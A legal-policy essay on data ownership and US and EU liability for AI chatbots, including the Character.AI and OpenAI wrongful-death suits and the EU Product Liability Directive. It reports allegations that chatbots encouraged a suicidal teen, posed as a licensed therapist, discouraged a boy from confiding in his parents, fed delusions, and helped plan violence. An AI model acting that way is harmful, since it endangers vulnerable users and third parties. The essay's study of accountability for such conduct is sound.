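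The UK Supreme Court is considering whether British law requires data privacy claims to meet a minimum level of seriousness. *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026) describes a claim by 432 current and former police officers whose pension statements went to out-of-date addresses. The court had not given judgment by October. Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims* reports that some lawyers think a win for the officers could bring back mass claims. That seems optimistic for claims against Clearview, because people who have never heard of the company have felt no distress about it, whereas the officers know their details went to the wrong address.

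Requiring damage makes sense because a harmless slip in a form could otherwise cost a company billions, as White Castle feared. But the requirement leaves harms spread thinly across many people to regulators, so a company they can't reach pays nothing for breaking the law.

### Ownership of personal data

Some proposals would go further than Illinois and make people the owners of their data. Kenneth Laudon's article *Markets and Privacy* (1996) proposed a national market in which people would deposit information about themselves in something like a bank and receive a share of what buyers paid for it. The *Own Your Own Data Act*, a bill that the Republican senator John Kennedy introduced in 2019, would have given Americans a property right in the data they generate online. The argument for ownership is that companies take too much data because nobody owns it and they get it for nothing. If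 they had to pay for it, they would take less, and the people it came from would receive money.

Ownership rights in photographs would probably have let Clearview lawfully buy the pictures it took without asking. Most of them were on websites with terms of service, and those terms could have transferred ownership from the users to the website. The website could then have sold the pictures to Clearview, and the people in them would have had no complaint against the company.

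Two American law professors made this objection in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2000. Jessica Litman's *Information Privacy/Information Property* anticipated Hugenholtz's argument about deepfakes. It argued that a property right in personal data would encourage the trade that privacy advocates want to restrain. People would sign their rights away on standard forms, much as they already do. Litman looked instead to tort law, particularly breach of trust, under which a company that receives information for one purpose would be liable for betraying the person who gave it.

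Pamela Samuelson's *Privacy as Intellectual Property?* raised three objections to property rights in personal data. Lawmakers grant copyrights and patents to encourage people to produce more, but there is no shortage of personal data. A buyer of property can normally resell it to anyone, whereas someone who gives a clinic her address usually cares where it goes next. A right to stop others from using facts about oneself also conflicts with free speech. Samuelson preferred to borrow from trade secret law, under which someone who receives information for one purpose generally needs new permission to use it for another.

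Paul Schwartz's *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data* (2004) proposes property rights in personal data with limits on resale and a right to withdraw. These limits answer much of the objection to treating personal data as property, but they also remove most of what distinguishes property from an ordinary privacy statute. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act took a similar approach in 2008 without describing people as owners of their data.

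Any payment would also be small. Clearview's estimated value divided by 60 billion images is less than half a cent per image, so someone with 50 photographs online would have received about 19 cents even if the company had distributed its entire value to the people pictured.

### How one person's sale reveals another

Data about one person often reveals something about others. Economists have since identified this as a deeper problem, which would remain even if everybody read the contract and bargained well. Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar worked out the consequences in *Too Much Data* (2022).

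Suppose a company buys DNA records to predict people's health, and would earn $7 from a complete record of any one person. Ana would suffer $3 of harm if the company had her record, and her sister Beth would suffer $6 if it had hers. Sisters share about half their DNA, so assume that each sister's record gives the company half of what it wants to know about the other.

Ana sells for $3. The company now knows half of Beth's secret, and she cannot get it back. Only $3 of her privacy is left to protect, so she will accept $3 for her own record. The company pays because the missing half is worth $3.50 to it. Beth receives $3 for $6 of harm. If Ana had expected Beth to sell, she would have accepted $1.50 by the same reasoning, and the company would have paid $4.50 in total for $9 of harm.

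The price of personal data can fall almost to nothing when a company can learn about someone from strangers' data. If the company can infer 99% of what it wants to know about Beth from thousands of people like her, she will sell the rest for 6 cents. The low price then looks like evidence that people don't care about their privacy, although Beth cares as much as she did at the start.

So far the sales have been worth more to the company than the harm they did to the sisters. Now suppose Beth is hiding an illness from her employer, so selling her data would do her $20 of harm and she refuses every offer. Ana still sells for $3, and the company still learns half of what it wants about Beth, who suffers $10 of harm and is paid nothing. The company gains $10.50 ($7 from knowing Ana and $3.50 from half-knowing Beth), while the sisters suffer $13 of harm. Ana gave informed consent and got a fair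 price, but the sisters and the company are together $2.50 worse off.

Acemoglu and his co-authors show that under some conditions people would be better off if the data market closed. Competition between platforms does not correct the low prices and can make the problem worse. The researchers suggest that an intermediary could process each person's data before a sale to remove what it reveals about others, although people would have to trust the intermediary with all their data. Their result depends on the leak being harmful. If Ana's record helps a doctor find a treatment for Beth, the effect reverses and people may sell too little data.

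A person's face reveals less about other people than their genes do, since a picture of Ana won't reliably identify Beth. But Ana can post a picture of them both on a public page. The Illinois act handles this case well because it requires a release from the person whose face the company scans, not from whoever uploaded the photograph. The act doesn't cover inferences, however. The Austrian postal company guessed a man's politics using what it had learned from other people, so it needed nothing from him.

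### Consent when each person loses little

Suppose Clearview had been able to ask 50 million people for consent, and each stood to lose $5 worth of privacy. Their total loss would have been $250 million, more than the company was worth. But someone who needs 20 minutes to understand the request has little reason to spend that time protecting $5, and her refusal would hardly affect what the company could do. Most people would click whichever button dismissed the message. So a consent requirement can fail even when a company obeys it, and the failure gets worse as the number of people grows.

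The Illinois requirement worked on Clearview for a different reason. The company could not collect millions of signed releases, so the rule operated as a ban for its private customers. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has explicitly prohibited AI systems that build face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet, and users cannot waive the prohibition. Legislation is a better way than individual consent to decide whether such a database should exist, because legislators can weigh the missing people it finds against the millions it exposes, which nobody deciding about her own photograph can do. A ban still needs a court that the company has to obey, which the ACLU had in Chicago but European regulators have not yet found.

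## The chatbot death suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Most people in Clearview's database lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, but a family that loses a child has a strong reason to sue, and a record of the child's conversations with a chatbot can show who is to blame. Since 2024, dozens of American claimants have sued chatbot companies over deaths and other injuries. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a court deciding, after hearing the evidence, whether a company must pay.

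### Sewell Setzer and his mother's claims

Character.AI is an app for exchanging messages with computer-generated characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded its maker, Character Technologies, in 2021, after Google refused to release a chatbot they had built there. In August 2024 Google licensed their technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion and rehired them both.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and up. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he fell in love with a character based on a queen from *Game of Thrones*, that some of their conversations were sexual, and that another character presented itself as a licensed therapist. He gave up basketball and spent more time alone. A real therapist treated him without knowing about the app. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days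 later he found it, told the character that he would come home to her, and received an encouraging reply. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in the federal court in Orlando that October. She argued that the app was defective and lacked adequate warnings, that the defendants were negligent, and that they had deceived users. Suing Google mattered because Character Technologies, which her lawyers described as "a shell of a company" after the 2024 deal, might have been unable to pay a large judgment.

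### What Judge Conway decided

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before anyone had tested the evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then give her a remedy. Conway's order of 21 May 2025, which Garcia (2025) attached to the *Testimony of Megan Garcia* for a Senate hearing, dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Her reasons included that the conduct was directed at Sewell and that his mother had not been present to witness it.

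On product liability, Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas and words as products. But she cited a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The judge there treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned its design, not the information it carried. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not from ideas or expressions within it.

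The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she thought it had not explained why words produced by a language model are speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a person makes any expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI tool. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

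The judge had only refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and the defendants could have raised that defense again once the evidence was in. Others soon overstated her ruling. Tech Justice Law, a group that helped bring the case, announced that the First Amendment did not apply. Courthouse News reported her as saying that language models are not speech. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) reported that she had rejected free speech rights for the chatbots themselves, which the defendants do not seem to have claimed.

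The judge held only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component supplier and for knowingly assisting Character.AI. She did not find that the app was defective, that it caused Sewell's death, or that Google was responsible. She left open whether a Florida court had power over the founders and gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that question.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, which left all these questions open. No appeals court had reviewed the ruling. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, had backed an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that defendants have no automatic right to appeal at that stage. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning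 persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### Product, service or book

Under strict product liability, a family would not have to prove that the company was careless. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that some lawyers call this body of law "highly punitive". So companies argue that a chatbot is a service, for which the usual standard is negligence, or a source of ideas, like a book.

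Older cases show how narrow the distinction between products and information can be. In 1991 the federal appeals court for California rejected a claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, holding that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. A chatbot can resemble either the book or the charts, depending on what the user asks it.

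Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) observes that courts increasingly avoid the general question of whether software is a product and ask whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, such as a safety mechanism or a default setting. A missing age check is easy to classify this way, but medical advice is harder. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They say this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. But the law judges doctors by negligence, so comparing ChatGPT to a doctor may not help them with strict liability. The EU has avoided much of this argument by listing software as a product in its new liability directive.

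### Showing that the design was defective

American courts use two main tests for a design defect, and the choice between them depends on the state.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed this test in 2015 and refused to require claimants to prove that a safer design was available. The test would have helped Garcia, since a parent who sees a rating for ages 12 and up does not expect sexual conversations. It is less useful where consumers have no settled expectations. California limits the test to matters within everyday experience, such as a car that explodes at a stop light, and jurors probably have no everyday sense of how a chatbot should respond to a person in despair.

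The risk-utility test weighs how likely and serious the harm is against the cost and drawbacks of a safer design. California lets claimants use it as an alternative to the consumer expectations test. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported their allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, a safer design was feasible and probably cheap. But ending the conversation may leave someone alone at the worst moment, and it would cut off nurses and novelists who discuss self-harm for their work.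 A jury would need to know how people fare when a chatbot ends these conversations and when it continues them, and the company holds most of that evidence.

The families in California have an advantage that claimants in the Grok cases might lack. California's Supreme Court held in 1974 that the state's rule against using later repairs as proof of fault does not apply to strict liability claims. The Raines can therefore try to show a jury the safeguards that OpenAI added after their son died.

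A company can also be liable for failing to warn. Garcia said that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway held that she did not also have to show a history of heeding warnings. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, asked whether Garcia would ever have seen a warning inside an app she did not use. The objection is fair, but it mostly shows that a warning for a 14-year-old should reach a parent, for instance when somebody installs the app.

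### Causation when a person acts on the output

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. They made exceptions for defendants such as hospitals that had custody of the person. Garcia conceded that nobody at Character Technologies had custody of Sewell. Conway found a duty of care under a broader principle of Florida law, which requires someone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it to take precautions. Garcia would still have had to prove that a breach of that duty caused the death.

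OpenAI's defence in the Raine case centres on causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The earlier thoughts don't defeat the claim by themselves, because in California a cause need only be a substantial factor in the harm. The referrals could hurt OpenAI as much as help it, because they are evidence both that a safeguard worked and that the system repeatedly detected a crisis while the conversation continued.

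Causation is harder to prove when lawyers rely on a pattern of deaths. Suppose that 40 of a chatbot's users would die by suicide in a year however the company designed it, and that a design flaw causes ten more deaths. If nothing distinguishes the cases, each family can show only a 20% chance that the flaw caused its loss, and a civil court requires more than 50%. All 50 families lose their cases, and the company pays nothing. If the flaw had caused 60 deaths instead of ten, each family could show a 60% chance, and the company would have to pay for all 100 deaths, including the 40 it did not cause.

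Transcripts can solve this problem for a family. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia entry, the Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from telling his parents about his thoughts. Such evidence is about one person, so it can distinguish his case from the average. A regulator, by contrast, could act on the ten extra deaths without knowing which ten they were.

### Victims who never used the chatbot

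In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits over the deaths. The executor of Adams's estate sued in California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. Both suits claim that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him.

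OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to let the state case go first. He refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that the duty to warn may differ between harm to oneself and harm to others. Adams's estate may have the simpler case because she made no choice that could break the chain of causation or reduce the damages, and she never accepted OpenAI's terms of use.

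A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Her suit raises the same question about harm to someone other than the user. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

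OpenAI's point about knowledge is a good answer to a claim that it should have called the police. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, which can include calling the police. But a therapist has a few dozen patients and knows them, while a chatbot company could meet the same duty only by scanning every user's conversations and reporting some. That would expose many people who meant no harm.

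That answer is weaker against a design claim, because a product's maker can be liable without having foreseen the particular victim. Florida extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976. OpenAI can predict that a few of its users will plan violence, though not which ones, and the voice-cloning provider in the phone fraud is in a similar position. The widow would still have to show that a better safeguard would have prevented the attack, since the gunman might have turned to a search engine instead.

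One woman went to court before anyone was badly hurt, saying that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. In April 2026 a judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended for about three weeks, until a further hearing (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. But the order depended on her knowing about the conversations, and most potential victims of a stranger do not know about such conversations.

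### The free-speech defence

*Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, makes the companies' case well. It draws on a long line of decisions in which courts rejected claims that works such as Dungeons & Dragons, video games and films had led someone to kill or to die by suicide. If authors were liable whenever a vulnerable reader acted on a story, publishers would print only what was safe for the most vulnerable reader. AEI also stresses that other users would lose conversations they value if a court ordered the app redesigned.

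AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised Conway for doubting that the output was speech. Goldman called that doubt plainly wrong, since speech means stringing words together, and pointed out that Barrett's remarks were not law. Both are probably right. A chatbot's explanation of a tax rule informs its reader just as a leaflet would, and a government that forbade chatbots to criticise it would be censoring what people may read.

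Words can still create liability, as they do in fraud, defamation and false advertising. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager had urged her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and rejected her free-speech defence. A game or a film is also the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot composes its replies for one person, sometimes over months, using what that person has confided. In that respect, Sewell's conversations with the chatbot resemble Carter's with her boyfriend more than they resemble a film. But Carter knew what she was urging, and nobody at Character Technologies chose the words that Sewell read.

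Goldman also criticized Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas in it. He argued that design is part of a developer's expression, and that nobody can discuss a defect without discussing what the app produces. The distinction does hold for some features. For example, the failure to check Sewell's age did not depend on what the characters said. But a complaint that a chatbot is too agreeable cannot be separated from what it writes.

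The OpenAI suits are more exposed to this objection than Garcia's was. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the claimants mainly allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm. These allegations all concern content. Claims about age checks, parental controls and what happens after the system detects a crisis avoid the problem.

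Goldman also argued that a missing age check cannot be a defect, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The Court did not decide whether a state could require them for a general chatbot.

### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. All but one of the eight are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed on 23 October with a suit that also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

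The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and others that its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. The states cite the app's age rating, an unfulfilled promise to spend more computing power on safety research, and guardrails that users could easily get around. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

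This approach avoids several of the families' difficulties. A state that alleges deception does not have to classify ChatGPT as a product or prove that it caused any particular death. Free speech is also a weaker defence, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising and the states are challenging what OpenAI told its customers. But the states must show that specific statements were misleading, and a court may treat a general assurance of safety as sales talk. Penalties would normally go to the state, not the families.

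The attorneys general have reason to expect a settlement, since Meta recently agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety on social media (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI answered that it has protections many other AI products lack, and that it wants policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company". It has a point about industry-wide policies, because a judgment or settlement binds only the defendant, and a teenager could switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

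The number of private suits against OpenAI is also growing. In February 2026, a California court agreed to coordinate twelve of them, including the Raines', as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026)). Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported in July that lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law (2026)).

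| Suit | Court | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal, Orlando | Settled, January 2026 |
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases, including *Raine* | California state court, San Francisco | Judge approved the claimants' lead lawyers, August 2026 |
| Soelberg's estate against OpenAI | Federal, San Francisco | Judge refused to pause the case, April 2026 |
| Alleged stalking victim against OpenAI | California state court, San Francisco | Temporary order on the man's account, April 2026 |
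| Florida State University shooting | Federal, Florida | OpenAI's request for dismissal pending, October 2026 |
| Ten states against OpenAI | Each state's own courts | Suits filed, June to October 2026 |

No trial date in any of these cases had been reported by early December.

### What changed before any judgment

Character Technologies announced new safety measures, including suicide prevention resources, on the day that Garcia sued, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. In November 2025, about 21 months after Sewell died, the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. That was the change most likely to have protected him.

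The lawsuits were only partly responsible for the restriction. In announcing it, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, Garcia had testified in the Senate the same month, and senators had proposed banning such chatbots for minors. The rating for ages 12 and up had also ended by August 2024, before Garcia sued. Yet much of what reporters and senators knew about Character.AI came from her complaint. Her suit probably worked mainly by informing people who could threaten the company with something worse than damages.

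OpenAI's changes follow a similar pattern. On the day the Raines sued, it published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, such as making emergency services easier to reach. It later added parental controls, and in August 2026, the month Meta settled, it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The timing suggests that legal risk mattered, but it isn't enough to separate the effect of the families' suits from that of threatened action by the states.

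A company can be under pressure long before a verdict. Chambers notes that a defendant who would eventually win may still have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments. When the parties settle, much of that material can stay out of public view. The public version of a brief that Garcia's lawyers filed in September 2025 blacks out what Shazeer said about Google's safety team, which protections the app lacked, and a message that Sewell sent minutes before his death. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

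This secrecy disadvantages other families, who do not know what Character Technologies paid and so cannot tell whether an offer to them is fair. Their lawyers may also have to fight for the same documents again, though the coordinated cases in San Francisco should reduce this repetition for claimants against OpenAI. Regulators can demand documents themselves, but they have to know what to ask for, and no judge will now publish findings about what went wrong with Character.AI in Sewell's case.

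Garcia had every right to settle and spare her family a trial, and a legislature could protect that choice while still limiting the secrecy. A 1990 Florida law forbids the state's courts to conceal information about a public hazard and makes private agreements to conceal it unenforceable. The law may not bind federal courts, where Garcia sued. Its definition of a hazard includes a dangerous "product", so the companies could also repeat the argument that a chatbot isn't one.

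## Europe's new Product Liability Directive and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

AI companies sued in Europe will soon find it hard to argue that their chatbots are not products. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products put on the market from that date.

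The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. As a result, Europeans' chances of winning a claim against an AI company now depend heavily on the kind of harm they suffered.

### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software, whether on a device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that gives software away as part of its business is not exempt, and open-source software is exempt only outside commercial activity. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Alex Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian who builds apps with AI, guessed that a free tool on a company's website would probably fall under the directive because of its business setting, but was not sure.

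The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book. This raises the mushroom encyclopedia problem again, because a provider could compare a chatbot's bad medical advice to a bad book. The injured user could answer that nobody had written the advice before the program ran, and that the preamble expressly covers damage that software causes "through its execution". The user has the better argument, but the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

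A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The public-expectation standard resembles the American consumer-expectation test. Judges must consider foreseeable use, including the predictable behaviour of children. A warning does not make a dangerous product safe. Releasing a better version also does not by itself show that the old one was defective.

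### Whom the victim can sue

If a start-up sells a health assistant under its own brand but builds it on a large company's model, an injured user can sue the start-up as the manufacturer. If the model was defective, she can also sue the large company as the maker of a component, and recover her full damages from either company. A contract cannot remove these rights, and member states may not cap her damages.

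When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can sue a company that handled at least two of the product's storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch. A shop becomes liable if she asks it to name one of these companies or its own supplier and it fails to do so within a month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace that made itself look like the seller.

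These rules respond to the problem that European regulators had with Clearview, which has no assets in Europe. They work better for physical goods than for AI, because an imported toaster usually has an importer with assets in the EU, whereas a customer can use a foreign AI service over the internet without an importer. The only defendant in the EU may then be the representative that the AI Act requires some foreign providers to appoint, which could be a small office with little money.

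### Defects that appear after the sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes that defence where the cause is software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates, so a provider that runs a model on its own servers always has control.

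Under the new Product Liability Directive, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour as it continues to learn remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that leaves a security flaw unfixed is liable for the resulting injuries, unless the owner ignored an update that would have fixed it.

A substantially modified product counts as a new one, which restarts the period for bringing claims, usually ten years. A chatbot that went on sale in 2025 stays under the old rules until its provider changes it in a way that increases the danger and that the original risk assessment did not foresee. Providers replace their models every few months, so early lawsuits may well depend on whether a new model was a new product or just an update.

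### Which losses count

The directive compensates people, not companies, for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Injury includes psychological harm if doctors recognise it as a medical condition. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Januschewsky points out that victims no longer bear the first €500 of property damage.

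People cannot claim under the directive for purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of a business that sells own-brand AI agents that act on a customer's behalf. The business is strictly liable if an agent injures somebody, but not if it loses the customer's money. The father who sent $15,000 to a cloned voice would have no claim either.

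### A patient and a dosing tool

Suppose that in January 2027 a Munich company launches an AI tool that recommends doses of medicine. An update in March changes how it reads kidney tests. On the tool's advice, a doctor then approves three times the right dose of a blood thinner for a hospital patient with weak kidneys. The patient receives it, bleeds into the brain and cannot go back to work.

Because liability is strict, the patient must prove only that the tool was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The hospital's records show the dose and the injury, but only the company knows how it tested the update.

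She can therefore ask the court to order disclosure, but she first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the records and a pharmacologist's opinion that the dose was indefensible. The company must then hand over the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets with redactions or closed hearings, and can make the company present technical material in a form that she and they can understand.

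The disclosure duty is a large change in countries where claimants have had little access to the other side's files. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that the Belgian government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond its existing rules. It also warns companies that messages with their in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states. In Germany, the chambers of industry and commerce urged lawmakers to preserve procedural fairness, especially in the disclosure rules, in DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

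If evidence is still missing, the patient can rely on five presumptions, each of which the company may rebut.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
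| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever was too difficult to prove, or both |

Suppose the company discloses everything, and the patient's expert still cannot explain why the model recommended that dose. The patient can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the model works, but she must also show that a defect is likely. The company's logs might show that the tool exceeded the guidelines for 1 in 40 patients with weak kidneys before the update and for 18 in 40 afterwards. The court would then presume a defect, and it would also presume causation because bleeding is a typical result of too much blood thinner. The company could still win by proving, for example, that a nurse had typed in the wrong test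 result.

How much the last presumption helps claimants depends on the usual standard of proof and on what "likely" means. It helps greatly where judges normally require near certainty, but adds little where a claimant already wins with a probability above 50%, unless courts accept a lower probability as "likely". The 50 families in the earlier example, who could each show only a 20% chance that a chatbot's design had caused a death, would probably still lose.

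The doctor's approval of the dose does not reduce what the company owes the patient, although the company may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. The patient can also sue the hospital for negligence. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this situation, in which an expert such as a doctor can make the effort to check an AI system's advice. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest in accuracy, which users cannot observe, but the doctor then has less reason to check because someone else will pay for a mistake. In the model, it is better to make the doctor liable only where checking is critical and liability would lead the doctor to do it. As the technology becomes more accurate, checking matters less and the case for developer liability gets stronger. The directive makes the developer liable and ordinary negligence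 law can make the hospital liable, so both have some incentive to prevent errors.

### Undiscoverable defects and national laws

The company also avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the company cannot rely on its own staff's ignorance. For a cloud service, the period lasts until the company gives up control, and a defect that nobody could have found at launch may be easy to find two years later. In the dosing case, the defence would fail because a simple comparison of doses before and after the update would have revealed the problem. It is more likely to succeed where a model behaves dangerously only in rare circumstances that no known test would have produced.

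Member states may keep older laws that deny companies this defence. They may also introduce new ones for particular types of product, if they notify the Commission and can justify the change in the public interest. A country could therefore drop the defence for medical AI, for example. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it entirely, that Hungary limits it for medicines, and that Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

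On most other points, states may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive. Many are late in transposing it. In late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. In Austria the justice ministry's draft had not become a government bill by 4 December. A directive does not generally bind private companies until a state has transposed it, so an Austrian patient might have to rely on the 1988 act. Judges would interpret that act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows.

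### An applicant and a hiring tool

Suppose the Munich company also sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down people with career gaps, who are more often women. A bookkeeper who spent four years caring for her children applies to a logistics firm, and the tool rejects her. The job would have paid €6,000 a year more than she earns now.

She has no claim under the directive, because she has lost only money and fair treatment. Even an email from the company's engineers admitting the bias would not change this. She cannot use the disclosure rules or the presumptions either, since they apply only to claims that the directive allows.

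She has some remedies. If she shows facts that suggest the employer discriminated, EU equality law makes the employer prove that it did not. She may also be able to claim damages under the GDPR. But the company that made the tool may have sold it to hundreds of employers, and to get damages from that company she would probably have to prove fault under national tort law.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

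The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 (Baker McKenzie, 2026), with cases like hers in mind. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed causation. The proposal would not have made anyone strictly liable.

The presumption would have connected a company's fault to what its system did. The bookkeeper would have had to show that the company broke a duty meant to prevent discrimination, that the breach probably influenced the ranking, and that the ranking kept her from getting the job. If the company had defied an order to disclose its tests, the court could have presumed the breach. Once these points were established, she would not have had to prove that a careless choice of training data caused her low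 score.

National law would still have decided which losses qualify for compensation. Some countries' tort law rarely compensates people for purely financial loss, and there she might have recovered nothing from the toolmaker even if she had proved everything. The proposal was modest, though neither its supporters nor its opponents tended to stress this.

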